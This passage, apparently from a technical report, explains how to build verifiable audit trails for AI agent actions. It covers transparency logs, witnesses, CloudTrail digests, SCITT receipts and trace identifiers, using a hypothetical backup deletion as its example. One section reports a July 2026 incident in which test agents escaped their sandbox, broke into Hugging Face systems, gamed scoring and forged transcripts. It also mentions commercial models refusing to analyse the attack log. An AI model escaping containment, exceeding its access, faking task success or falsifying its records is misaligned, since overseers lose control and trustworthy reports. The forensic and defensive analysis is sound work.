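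The receipt in step 2 is weaker than an inclusion proof, because the log can issue it before adding the certificate to the tree. An operator could issue the receipt and then leave the certificate out. Anyone who has the receipt can later demand an inclusion proof, and if the operator cannot produce one, the signed receipt is evidence of misconduct. This check can happen hours after the browser loads the page, which keeps browsing fast, but a victim may learn of the fraud too late.

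CT version 2.0 is still classed as experimental, and newer log software does not necessarily implement it. Transparency.dev's *Introducing TesseraCT* describes a log server that instead uses the Static CT API, in which the log publishes its tree as ordinary files that any web server can deliver.

### Split views and witnesses

None of the proofs so far stops an operator from showing different readers different versions of the log, which is called a *split view*. Suppose the developer of the agent platform runs the log. The developer could show Maria's employer a tree in which entry 6 is the deletion of the production backup, and show the insurer a tree in which entry 6 is something harmless. Each reader can check inclusion proofs and confirm that its own version only ever grows. All these checks will pass, but comparing roots would reveal the difference.

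Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a log can get around CT's auditing by showing inconsistent versions of itself, and conclude that readers must treat each log as a trusted third party. This is awkward for a system meant to reduce the need for trust, and they leave the solution to other work.

Crosby and Wallach proposed that readers pass the roots they receive to several auditors, who then demand proofs that those roots are consistent with each other. Whoever adds an entry should pass on the new root immediately. Otherwise, that person could later collude with the operator to change the entry. Alternatively, the operator can publish each root where everyone will see the same one. At least one auditor must be incorruptible.

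A *witness* keeps the latest tree head it has approved for a log. When the log's operator presents a new one, the witness asks for a consistency proof and countersigns the new tree head if the proof is correct. Readers accept only tree heads with enough countersignatures. Transparency.dev's *Tile-Based Transparency Logs* describes the purpose of witnessing as protection against split views.

If a tree head needs countersignatures from $k$ of $n$ witnesses, any two groups of $k$ witnesses share at least $2k - n$ members. With a four-out-of-five rule, two conflicting tree heads can both pass only if at least three witnesses sign both, which an honest witness would never do. With a three-out-of-five rule, one dishonest witness could be enough. However, under the stricter rule the log cannot publish an acceptable tree head when two witnesses are offline.

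A witness needs to store only a tree head for each log and does not read the entries. Running one therefore takes few resources, and a company's auditor, its insurer and a trade association could each reasonably do it. If all five witnesses belong to the company that runs the log, the countersignatures add very little protection.

### CloudTrail's digest files

AWS customers can get a form of hash chain for their cloud audit trail without building it themselves. If they turn on log file validation for a CloudTrail trail, AWS delivers a *digest file* every hour. Each digest file lists the log files delivered in that hour, with a SHA-256 hash of each, and contains the hash and signature of the previous digest file, according to AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure*. AWS signs each digest file, using a different private key for each geographic region.

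In Maria's case, the next digest would contain a hash of the log file that records the deletion. An engineer who later edited the file would change its hash, and could not sign a matching digest without AWS's key.

AWS also delivers a signed digest for each hour in which nothing happened. These empty digests partly solve the problem of missing newest entries, because a lack of activity cannot explain a missing digest. An investigator can check the chain with the `validate-logs` command, which starts from the newest digest in the chosen period and works backwards, checking each signature and then each log file. It then prints the period requested and the period for which it found results. If the second ends well before the first, somebody may have removed the latest digests.

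The command needs a connection to AWS and works only on files in their original storage location, so an outside auditor with a downloaded copy must write a separate checking tool or get read access to the company's storage. It also checks only log files listed in a digest, so a forged extra file would not cause an error. The investigator therefore has to confirm that the file containing the deletion appears in the command's detailed output.

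Anyone with sufficient rights can also turn validation off. AWS gives the example of a company that turns it off at noon on January 2 and on again at noon on January 10. No digest will cover the log files from those eight days, and the new chain starts with a digest whose fields for the previous digest are empty. If someone stops logging altogether, the last digest can cover events up to and including the stop command, so the record may show who gave it. Gaps can also appear without tampering. After a delivery fault, AWS may deliver digests out of order, which makes the chain look broken for a while, and it adds separate backfill digests for log files that it processed late.

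AWS does not use outside witnesses for these digests, so the scheme protects the record from the customer's staff and intruders but not from AWS. That seems acceptable in a dispute over Maria's backup, because AWS has no obvious stake in who is to blame. It would be less acceptable if the dispute were over whether AWS had lost the backup. The digests sit in the customer's storage, so AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* recommends MFA Delete for them. Copying each digest to an account that the engineers cannot reach would be better still.

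### Running a log or using someone else's

The digests cover only what CloudTrail records, and it doesn't record Maria's request or the hand-over from run 3 to run 7. To protect records of those events, the company needs a log it can write to.

For about a decade the usual software was Trillian, from a team at Google. It has served CT, Sigstore (a project for signing software) and the checksum database of the Go programming language. Its developers have now put it in maintenance mode and recommend that new users first try its successor, Tessera. Transparency.dev's *Tessera v1.0 is here* announces the first stable version of Tessera, a library that developers build into their own program rather than run as a separate service. It works on Google's cloud, AWS or an ordinary disk, and has built-in support for witnesses. Its developers report more than 10,000 new entries a second on a disk and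 5,000 on Google's cloud, far more than a company with a few hundred agents would need.

Valsorda (2025), in *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, added a Tessera log to a small web service that stores people's public encryption keys, so that users could catch the operator handing out false keys. The addition took fewer than 500 lines of code. With each key, the service sends a proof containing the entry's position in the log, the necessary hashes and a signed tree head, and the recipient's program checks it without contacting the log again. Valsorda compares such a proof to a "fat signature" and argues that it can be used wherever an ordinary digital signature can. Replacing signatures with these proofs would be a modest change for a company that already signs its agents' log entries.

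Sigstore's log, Rekor, is available as a public service, and companies can also run a private copy. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announced a redesigned version based on Tessera. The old version was still running alongside it, and Sigstore promised a year's notice before it stops taking entries. The new version adds entries in batches, so a reply takes a few seconds, but the reply contains an actual inclusion proof. Witnessing was missing at launch, but the developers enabled it in the next version a month later, in November 2025, according to Sigstore's *Releases*.

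Rekor was built to record signatures on software, and version 2 accepts entries only for signed files and signed statements about them. Maria's company could sign each night's log and enter its hash. The public service is poorly suited to recording individual agent actions because anyone can read it and see at least how often the company signs something. It also does not store the signed statements, so the company must keep those and the proofs.

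Keeping the proofs matters because logs do not last forever. Sigstore starts a new Rekor log periodically and freezes the old one soon afterwards. CT logs close too. In *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2* (Ayer and Valsorda, 2026), Valsorda reports that he put a closed log back online for reading so that monitors would stop raising alarms. To a monitor, a planned shutdown looks much like an operator hiding something. An investigator with a saved proof, the signed tree head and the log's public key can still check an entry after the log is gone.

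### Signed statements and receipts

Each of these logs has its own format, so a program written for one cannot use a receipt from another. SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust) is an attempt at a common format. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), an IETF standard published in June 2026, defines it. SCITT was written for software supply chains, where the statements might be lists of components or results of security tests, but the log does not interpret their content, and an IETF draft already proposes using it for agents' actions.

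An *issuer* signs a statement. In Maria's case the issuer could be the agent platform, and the statement could be that run 7 requested the deletion of a particular backup. The operator of the log, called a *transparency service*, then does the following:

1. It authenticates the program that submits the statement.
2. It checks the issuer's signature.
3. It applies its *registration policy*, a set of conditions for accepting statements.
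4. It adds the statement to the log.
5. It returns a receipt, which contains an inclusion proof and the service's signature.

The sample receipt in the standard is for the last entry in a log of eight, and its proof consists of three hashes, like the proof for entry 6. Anyone with the service's public key can check a receipt offline. The registration policy must also be in the log, so that an auditor can later repeat the check the service made when it accepted a statement.

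The issuer can submit a hash of the statement's content and keep the content private. That would suit a request like Maria's, which might contain a password or a customer's name. The company then has to store the original text reliably, because no one can read what she wrote from the hash alone.

If someone steals the service's signing key, the standard allows the service to roll back even an append-only log to a point before the theft and issue new receipts from there. This is defensible because the alternative is to keep entries that nobody can trust, but a genuine entry made after the theft would lose its place in the log. Registering important statements with two independent services, which the standard also permits, reduces that risk.

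The standard defines the format of statements and receipts, but programs also need an agreed way to submit and retrieve them. *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026) covers that part and was still a draft in May 2026. A company that adopts SCITT now may have to adapt its software when the draft changes.

### False entries and missing entries

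A log can have a valid tree and five independent witnesses and still be full of false entries. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) explains that a thief who has taken over a developer's identity can sign a malicious package, and Rekor will accept the signature like any other. The log helps only if the real developer monitors it and notices a signature she did not make. Birkholz and colleagues also say that registering a statement proves only that its issuer produced it.

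For agents, a mistake is more likely than a theft. Suppose run 3 summarises Maria's request as "delete last year's backups", dropping the word "test", and the platform logs the summary. The log will preserve the wrong request for years, with valid proofs that nobody has altered the entry. The platform should therefore log Maria's own words before any model processes them.

It should also log them before the agent starts work. If witnesses countersigned a tree head containing her request at 01:55, nobody can have written that request after the deletion at 02:13 to excuse the deletion or blame her. None of the cloud audit trails or tokens offers comparable evidence of a mandate. The witnesses' evidence depends on a reliable time, which someone besides the log's operator should vouch for. Rekor's second version, for example, no longer returns signed timestamps, and its users get them from a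 separate service. In SCITT, the order of entries can't substitute for a reliable time, because statements may enter the log in a different order from the one in which their issuers signed them.

Omissions are harder to deal with than false entries. A consistency proof shows that nobody has removed an entry, but an entry the platform never submitted leaves no trace in the tree. Birkholz and colleagues recognise that issuers may register some statements and withhold others, and advise anyone relying on a statement to reject it if it has no receipt from a trusted service.

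That advice works for certificates because a certificate is useless until a browser accepts it, and the browser can require a receipt first. Similarly, Valsorda describes how the Go language's download tool verifies an inclusion proof for every package it downloads. In both cases, the program that an unlogged item would harm does the checking. But when run 7 asks AWS to delete a backup, AWS checks the credentials and the access rules and then deletes it. AWS doesn't require a receipt, and the standard deletion request has no place for one, so the agent can delete the backup without an entry in the company's log.

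A company can apply a rule like the browser's by using a gateway that holds the only credentials for deleting backups. Before each call, the gateway logs the intended action and waits for an inclusion proof. After the call, it logs the result with the request identifier that AWS returned. If the gateway fails between these two entries, the log contains an intention without a result, and an investigator knows to look for the deletion in CloudTrail. Rekor's batching causes a delay of a few seconds, which would be tolerable for deletions but would slow down an agent that reads thousands of files. A private Tessera log can be much faster, and Valsorda turned off batching in his to reduce the delay.

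The rule holds only while the gateway's credentials are the only ones. A call made with a stray token, like the one in the PocketOS incident, would leave no entry in the company's log, and every proof would still be valid.

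## Reconstructing an action from separate records

If no gateway has logged the request, the run and the deletion together, an investigator has to connect the separate records after the damage is done. In Maria's case, the investigator starts from a single log line, the deletion event, and works backwards to the sentence she typed.

### From the deletion back to Maria

Assume that the company had set things up reasonably well. Run 7 presented a version of token t-41, addressed to AWS, and AWS gave it a role session under backup-cleaner in return. The investigator then needs six records:

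| Record | Who keeps it | Join key that leads to it |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion event | AWS | The backup's identifier, `snap-05f4example` |
| Event for the start of the role session | AWS | The access key ID, `ASIAEXAMPLE` |
| Issue of the token | The company's authorization server | The token identifier, t-41, if the session name includes it |
| Run | The agent platform | The run identifier, run-7, from the token's `act` claim |
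| Maria's request | The agent platform | A request number or trace identifier |
| Policy in force | AWS and the company | None, only the time of the deletion |

The access key ID is the best of these keys for matching records because AWS creates it automatically. When AWS issues temporary credentials, CloudTrail logs a separate event containing their access key ID, and the records of calls made with those credentials normally contain it too. An investigator can match the IDs to find when somebody requested the session, along with the session name and network address.

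The access key ID can't distinguish between runs that share a session. Programming libraries keep temporary credentials and reuse them until they expire, so a platform that runs fifty agents inside one program may request only one session from AWS, even if no developer chose this. The access key ID then identifies only the platform, and the investigator must again guess which of the fifty agents made the call.

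No ready-made key links the session to the token. AWS's event for this kind of exchange includes the token's subject, but that may be the same for every job that Maria starts. The platform can supply a key by using a session name such as "run-7.t-41". The authorization server must also have logged the token exchange. If it logs only sign-ins, the investigator has a token identifier that matches no record.

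Run 7 will have ended long before anyone looks for it. In older investigations, according to a commentary in SC Media, one could interview the employee or examine the service account. With a short-lived agent, investigators have only what the organisation saved while the agent ran. The commentary recommends saving who created the agent, what permissions it had or inherited, which systems it used, whether it started other agents and when it ended.

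The run's identifier also has to be unique. An identifier like "run-7" is a poor choice in practice, because a platform that restarts its numbering every night will reuse it every night. A long random identifier avoids this.

The investigator can trace run 7 to Maria only if the platform's log records that run 3 started run 7 and which of Maria's messages run 3 was working on. If she wrote "delete last year's test backups" and, ten minutes later, "do the same for the others", the investigator needs both messages and their order.

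A deletion event doesn't record the policy version, so the investigator has to find the one that was current at 02:13:24. AWS stores at most five versions of a policy that a customer manages as a separate object, and someone has to delete one before saving a sixth. It stores no earlier versions of a policy written directly into a role. CloudTrail's events for the edits may contain the old text, if a trail has kept them. Edits also take a little time to reach all of AWS's systems, so a change made seconds before the deletion may not have applied to it.

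Reconstructing an action also requires the company's own rules as they stood at the time. Whether an engineer had to approve the deletion of a production backup may depend on an internal web page that somebody has since rewritten.

It helps to note beside each link whether an identifier matched or the investigator inferred the link from the timing. If four links are exact matches and one is a guess, the conclusion about who deleted the backup is still a guess. It also helps to trace the chain in the other direction, starting from Maria's request and listing everything that run 3 and run 7 did. If run 3 found twelve test backups but the runs deleted thirteen backups, this check will reveal the extra deletion.

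### What a trace adds

Developers already have a standard way to pass an identifier from one program to the next, although they created it to find slow and failing calls. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, calls it Trace Context. A program that follows it adds a line like this to each web request:

```
traceparent: 00-8a3c60f7d188f8fa79d48a391a778fa6-5b1f0c2e9d7a4436-01
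```

The first two characters are the version of the format. The next 32 are the trace identifier, which stays the same for the whole job. The 16 after that identify the step making the call and change from call to call. The final 01 means the caller may be recording this trace; 00 would mean it is not.

OpenTelemetry software can create these lines. Each span it records contains its own identifier, its parent's identifier and any details the developer adds. In Maria's case, the deletion's span would descend from run 7's span, which would lead back to the span in which run 3 handled her request.

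OpenTelemetry has a standard field, `aws.request_id`, for the identifier that AWS returns with each response. If the deletion span contains the same identifier as the CloudTrail event, the investigator can go directly from the event to the run, without using the role session or the token. The longer route is still worth following because the agent platform wrote the trace and its developer may be at fault, whereas AWS and the authorization server wrote the other records. If both routes lead to run 7, the developer can't easily have invented the result.

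A trace links calls, but it does not prove who made them. A `traceparent` line is unsigned, so any program can copy or invent one. If a developer's code leaves run 7's value in memory, another run's deletion will appear in run 7's trace. A detail such as "user = maria" is only text that the platform added, perhaps without checking any login. A trace also does not prove permission, because a permitted deletion and one made with a stolen password can produce identical spans. The investigator needs the token to establish identity and the access rules to establish permission.

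Traces also tend to end when a request passes from one organisation to another. W3C's standard lets a service discard an incoming identifier and start a new trace, and a storage company has good reason to do that when it doesn't know the sender.

The most common reason for a missing trace is probably *sampling*. Storing every span is expensive, so companies keep only some traces. With *head sampling*, the software selects which traces to keep when each job starts, for example by choosing one in ten at random, so it may discard the trace of a job that later deletes a production backup. With *tail sampling*, the software collects the spans before selecting, so a company can keep every trace that contains a deletion.

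Tail sampling suits agents better, but the software normally waits only a limited time for spans to arrive. An agent that pauses for an hour until someone approves a step can outlast that wait, and the part of the trace with the deletion may then be kept or dropped separately from the part with the request. For destructive actions, an ordinary log entry with the trace identifier, written outside the sampling system, is safer.

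### When only the time is left

Without a shared identifier, an investigator compares timestamps. Even accurate clocks give different times for one call, because the platform may log when it sent the request while CloudTrail logs when AWS finished handling it. Clocks that have drifted apart add to the difference and can reverse the order of events, so that a deletion appears to happen before the token that permitted it was issued.

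The investigator can often measure the difference between the two logs' timestamps. If fifty other calls have a request identifier in both logs, subtracting one timestamp from the other for each call shows the usual gap. Correcting for that gap can narrow the search for the call without an identifier.

How much the remaining uncertainty matters depends on how busy the role is. Take a deliberately extreme case in which 300 runs share backup-cleaner and each deletes something every ten seconds. The platform's log shows that run 7 made a deletion call at 02:13:24 but omits the backup's identifier. If the clocks may disagree by two seconds in either direction, the matching event could be anywhere in a four-second window, and the expected number of candidates is

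$$300 \times \frac{1}{10\ \text{s}} \times 4\ \text{s} = 120.$$

With a separate session name for each run, the investigator can ignore the other 299 runs. The expected number of events from run 7 in any four-second window is

$$\frac{1}{10\ \text{s}} \times 4\ \text{s} = 0.4.$$

So the window will usually contain no event from that run other than the one in question. If run 7 deletes at exact ten-second intervals, the window can't contain a second deletion. If its deletions come at random times, the chance of at least one more in the same window is $1 - e^{-0.4}$, or about 33%, and the investigator needs the backup's identifier.

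Few companies delete thirty backups a second. If each of the 300 runs deleted one backup an hour, the window would contain a third of a deletion on average, and the time alone would often be enough to identify the run. The larger figures are more realistic for agents that read files, and knowing which run saw a customer's data can be just as important.

A second calculation concerns the whole chain. Between the six records in the table there are five hops. If each hop keeps its identifier 95% of the time, and the losses are independent, the share of actions with a complete chain is

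$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77.$$

Nearly a quarter of all actions would then have a gap, although every individual record looks good. To keep 99% of chains complete, each hop would need to keep its identifier about 99.8% of the time. If one of the five hops depends on traces, of which the company samples one in ten, the share of complete chains falls to $0.1 \times 0.95^4$, or about 8%.

The assumption of independence is probably wrong. Losses are likely to cluster, since a service that doesn't log token identifiers omits them every time, and a crash can destroy several records at once. If the same 5% of actions lose their identifiers at every hop, 95% of chains survive, but only 75% do if no action loses more than one identifier. The average survival rate is also a poor guide to the actions somebody needs to investigate, because those often involve crashes or unusual routes.

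### How many companies could make the match

Shared identities are common enough for the first calculation to matter. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a Cloud Security Alliance survey that asked how an agent's identity usually appears when it acts. Of the respondents, 43% said that agents used shared or generic service accounts, 36% said that agents had their own identities, and 31% said that agents used human users' identities. The figures total more than 100% because many organisations use several methods.

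The survey ran online in January 2026 and drew 228 responses from IT and security professionals. Aembit, an identity-software vendor, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, 32% of respondents could distinguish the activity of agents from that of people "very clearly". In its press release, the Alliance described the other 68% as organisations that "can't clearly distinguish" between the two. That figure is the survey's best-known result, but it is weaker than it sounds because it presumably includes respondents who could tell the two apart fairly well.

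The same respondents were much more optimistic about tracing. Baron reports that 69% agreed they could trace an agent's actions back to "the underlying context or initiator", though only 25% agreed strongly. A company might be able to trace an action with some effort even if it can't immediately tell whether an agent took it. But "context" is a broad term, and a respondent whose log leads only to the agent platform could truthfully agree.

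In the alliance's other survey, for Strata Identity, 28% met a harder test of being able to trace an agent's actions reliably and in all environments. The Cloud Security Alliance's own summary uses the looser of the two reported wordings, which counts a trace to "a human or system". Only 21% kept a current register of their agents. Without one, an investigator who finds an unfamiliar run identifier may not know whose agent it was.

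### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Surveys measure what people think they could reconstruct, but in July 2026 several organisations had to reconstruct a real incident. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models when agents running on them escaped their test environment and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not asked them to do this. Their task was a set of exercises called ExploitGym, and many of them were looking for a way to cheat.

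Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, states that the company had a log of more than 17,000 events but did not know which model was responsible. The company used language models to read the log, rebuild the timeline, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys, which took hours instead of days. Commercial models refused the work because the log was full of attack commands, so Hugging Face ran an open-weight model on its own machines. This also kept the credentials in the log from leaving the company.

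A fuller timeline followed on 27 July. According to the figures skybrian quotes from it in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face sorted about 17,600 recovered actions into about 6,280 clusters. The actions came from the agent's logs on a code sandbox, an environment for running programs. Much of the evidence was therefore what the intruder had left behind, and it was incomplete. In Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, Brian Kuan, who develops a logging tool for agents, says that by Hugging Face's own account it could retrieve only some of the agent's logs and found reconstruction by hand impractical. Kuan hopes to earn money from such logs, but the point about reconstruction by hand is plausible. Help Net Security calculates that a person reading one action a minute would need twelve days without a break to read them all.

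OpenAI had the opposite problem. It had records of its agents but did not know that they had broken into Hugging Face. A shared credential made this worse, as in the backup-cleaner example but on a larger scale. According to OpenAI's technical report, many research workloads used the same credential for Artifactory, the internal service that supplied agents with software packages. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, after agents had broken into Artifactory itself.

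There had been earlier warnings. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. The responders matched the records correctly and traced it to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test need not stop. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognize the significance of the agents' messages at the time.

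OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their records on 20 July. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face three days earlier, but only as a customer asking about its own data. Then, while investigating a new alert, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an account at a third company. They reported the credentials to Hugging Face and learned that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. Hugging Face had also found the same account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. Willison, a programmer who compiled a timeline from OpenAI's conference talk on the incident, says his favourite detail is that OpenAI discovered its own role by asking for the credentials to be revoked.

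Nobody had designed these values as join keys. The server name alone would have shown that traffic had passed through OpenAI. The credentials were more useful because they connected particular files on one side with particular thefts on the other.

### Matching messages to runs

The most detailed account of who did what comes from three outsiders. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their two main sources were a copy of the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each with the actions and written reasoning of one run.

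They joined the two by matching messages on the board to the transcript actions that wrote them. To check how complete the transcripts were, they searched for the authors of 100 random messages, and estimated that the runs in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Most transcripts had small gaps, however, so they estimated that they could see a bit over 90% of the agents' board activity.

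Some gaps arose when the system reset an agent's environment, which erased the latest part of the transcript but not the messages the agent had already posted. Messages from the erased period therefore have no matching action in the transcript. Finding them requires an outer join, because an inner join would omit them.

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. Wijk and colleagues estimated those times and checked their method against 20 actions whose exact times OpenAI had retrieved. Their hour-by-hour account of the attack relies on these estimates, and they warn of small errors.

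The agents had chosen their own names, which also confused the investigators. "PHASEONE" appeared in many messages, and the investigators thought it was a stage in one of the agents' projects until they learned on their third visit that it was part of an agent's name. A second agent with the same task had adopted a similar name and taken over much of the first one's work.

Most transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so the investigators had AI agents do much of the analysis, using about $400,000 in model credits provided by OpenAI. The agents' mistakes included leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. The model that did the analysis was also one of the two involved in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

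### Why the figures differ

The published numbers look inconsistent mainly because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 17,600 | Actions that Hugging Face recovered | Hugging Face's timeline, quoted by skybrian |
| About 1,200 | Agents that used the message board from 8 to 13 July | Wijk and colleagues |
| About 700 | Agents from that group that joined the attack | Wijk and colleagues |
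| More than 70,000 | Messages and files that agents posted on the board | Wijk and colleagues |
| About 1.2 million | Board entries that held those messages and files | Wijk and colleagues |

Agents split each file into hundreds or thousands of entries, which explains the last figure. There are more transcripts than agents because OpenAI supplied two overlapping sets: 1,196 transcripts from a search for the board's address, and an earlier set from a search for signs of the intrusion.

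The figure of 17,600 is the easiest to misread, because Hugging Face's later timeline counts only the actions that the company could recover. Its first disclosure refers to the "full attacker action log" and to "tens of thousands" of actions. Dubach adds up the timeline's daily totals and gets 17,613. That is about 25 actions for each of the 700 agents, which seems very few for runs whose transcripts often contain millions of words or word fragments. Some agents took part only briefly, and not everything they did would have left a trace on that sandbox. Even so, the recovered actions are probably a small part of what the agents did.

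The dates differ for similar reasons. OpenAI starts its account of the intrusion on 8 July, when agents in the latest round of tests reached the public internet, as other agents had in May. Hugging Face's reconstruction covers about four and a half days, from the first recovered action at 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. The agents were inside the company's systems for only about two and a half of those days, because they didn't enter production until 11 July. That was also the busiest day, with 7,677 actions, or 44% of the total, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

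Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. OpenAI took until 20 July to connect its agents to the intrusion, nine days after they entered Hugging Face's production systems.

### What the records could not settle

Hugging Face, working from its own evidence, described a single autonomous agent or an agent system. Investigators needed OpenAI's transcripts to count 700 agents. An outside victim can see the calls that reach its servers and the credentials sent with them, but may be unable to tell one persistent run from hundreds that share their findings.

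Accounts of the agents' purpose also differed. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's inference that the agent expected to find the benchmark's reference solutions at Hugging Face. OpenAI's report likewise treats the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who read the agents' written reasoning, concluded that the agents spent most of their effort learning how the automatic scoring worked. Many of the agents already considered their exercises impossible and wanted to know how to fake success. The transcripts are better evidence of purpose than server logs, though a model's written reasoning may not fully explain why it acts.

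Wijk and colleagues do not know why a large share of the agents stopped at about the same time early on 12 July. They found a few exchanges between agents outside the main message board but could not say exactly how many they had missed. They also could not rule out that a small part of the activity came from models other than the two they had identified.

A more serious doubt is whether the transcripts are accurate. Agents had worked out how to make a transcript show a different command or result from the real one, because they wrongly expected the scoring system to check how they had reached their answers. Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases they found were small and obvious tests, but a skilful forgery would be harder to find. Their automated search had also missed at least one case they knew about.

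OpenAI's report seems to contradict this. It states that no attempt OpenAI observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both statements could be true if those logs were separate from the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators. But Wijk and colleagues assumed that a grader checking the agents' methods would have used transcripts like theirs.

For Maria's company, this is a reason to trust CloudTrail over the platform's transcript if the two disagree about which backup run 7 deleted. AWS writes the CloudTrail event on systems that the agent does not normally control. OpenAI could not count on that separation for the message board, because by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents had deleted or changed messages before the copy was made,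 but they could not rule it out.

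## Proposals for a single record of actor, action and authority

The investigator in Maria's case needed six records because they shared no identifier. Several proposals published in 2026 would link such records in advance, so that the entry for a deletion points to the request behind it. They differ over who should write the entry, when, and how much an outsider must accept without being able to check.

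### The IETF audit architecture

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) is the broadest of these proposals and reached its second version in September. Kühlewind and Birkholz argue that existing logs capture isolated events without linking what the user wanted, who delegated what, what was permitted and what happened. In their example, a user asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. Without linked records, the user can't tell which of the three agents made the mistake or whom to ask for a refund.

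Under the proposal, every party records its own part. The user's software records requests and approvals, agents record their decisions and hand-overs, and services record what they carried out. These records are linked by the *audit context*, a set of identifiers that travels with every call. It contains a trace identifier for the whole job, the identifier of the preceding record, the actor, the party for whom it is acting, the delegation chain, and a reference to the current permissions. Kühlewind and Birkholz regard the W3C's Trace Context as a possible basis that would need extending to cover identity, delegation and permission.

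They suggest sending the context either in web headers with names such as `Audit-Trace-ID` and `Audit-On-Behalf-Of`, or in an `audit` claim inside the access token. The claim is better evidence because the authorization server signs it, whereas any program that relays the request can alter an ordinary header. But the claim is fixed when the server issues the token. If run 7 makes thirteen deletions with one token, the claim cannot change to refer to the step before each deletion.

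The context also repeats the delegation chain as a plain list of names, which is easier to log than nested `act` claims. The list and the claims could disagree, and Kühlewind and Birkholz leave how to reconcile them to a later specification. Until that specification exists, an investigator should prefer the signed claims.

### Four records of one deletion

The draft has four types of record:

- *Interaction records* cover prompts, model responses, instructions, approvals and refusals.
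- *Delegation records* show who passed authority to whom, with its scope and limits.
- *Authorization transition records* show each change in permissions, from the initial grant to revocation or expiry. Replaying them in order gives the permissions in force at any moment.
- *Action records* show calls to tools and services.

For the night of the deletion, they might look like this:

```
{
  "event_id": "int-001",
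  "trace_id": "tr-4471",
  "timestamp": "2026-09-14T01:54:40Z",
  "type": "interaction",
  "actor": { "type": "user", "id": "maria" },
  "content": "Delete last year's test backups"
}

{
  "event_id": "del-002",
  "trace_id": "tr-4471",
  "parent_id": "int-001",
  "timestamp": "2026-09-14T01:58:00Z",
  "type": "delegation",
  "delegator": { "type": "agent", "id": "run-3" },
  "delegatee": { "type": "agent", "id": "run-7" },
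  "scope": ["backups:delete"],
  "constraints": { "expires_at": "2026-09-14T02:28:00Z" }
}

{
  "event_id": "auth-003",
  "trace_id": "tr-4471",
  "parent_id": "del-002",
  "timestamp": "2026-09-14T01:58:00Z",
  "type": "authorization_transition",
  "previous_state": { "scope": ["backups:list", "backups:delete"] },
  "new_state": { "scope": ["backups:delete"] },
  "trigger": { "type": "token_exchange" },
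  "actor": { "type": "service", "id": "login.example.com" }
}

{
  "event_id": "act-004",
  "trace_id": "tr-4471",
  "parent_id": "int-001",
  "timestamp": "2026-09-14T02:13:24Z",
  "type": "action",
  "actor": { "type": "agent", "id": "run-7" },
  "on_behalf_of": { "type": "user", "id": "maria" },
  "action": {
    "type": "api_call",
    "target": "backup.amazonaws.com",
    "operation": "DeleteRecoveryPoint",
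    "resource": "snap-05f4example"
  },
  "delegation_chain": ["maria", "run-3", "run-7"],
  "authorization": {
    "scope": ["backups:delete"],
    "expires_at": "2026-09-14T02:28:00Z"
  }
}
```

The field names are provisional, since Kühlewind and Birkholz call their examples placeholders. They give no example for an interaction record, so the first record here follows the pattern of the others. A search for tr-4471 returns all four records, and the deletion's `parent_id` points directly to Maria's sentence.

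The `resource` field is an addition to the draft's sample action record, which contains a service and an operation (creating a calendar event) but neither the object acted on nor the outcome. With only those fields, Maria's company would know that run 7 deleted a backup but not which one. A company that builds on the samples now should add the object and the outcome.

The investigator needs a fifth record to divide the blame between the two runs. The delegation record shows the scope that run 3 passed on but not the instruction that went with it. Kühlewind and Birkholz count dialogue between agents as interaction, so the instruction can have its own interaction record, which would show whether run 3 passed on the word "test".

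The draft still contradicts itself in places. Its text makes the user the `sub` of every token issued for a job, but its sample token has the agent as `sub` and includes the user only in the plain list of names. Software written from the sample would log the agent as the user. One passage also assigns action records to the agent, while another calls for tools and services to record each request as it reached them, "not as reported by the Agent".

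The service's version is the stronger evidence, but Maria's company uses AWS, whose CloudTrail events have no field for the trace identifier. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their architecture does not solve the problem of a hostile service that refuses to record what happened. A cooperative service that lacks the right field causes much the same problem and is far more common.

### A separate auditing service

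The records go to an *auditing service*, which converts them into a standard form, signs them with its own key and registers them in a SCITT-style transparency log. Kühlewind and Birkholz separate this service from the user, the agent and the tools because an agent's own records may help its developer but cannot settle a dispute with someone who distrusts that developer. They treat the agent as untrusted throughout and the store of records as only partly trusted, and rely on the services' own records to corroborate the store.

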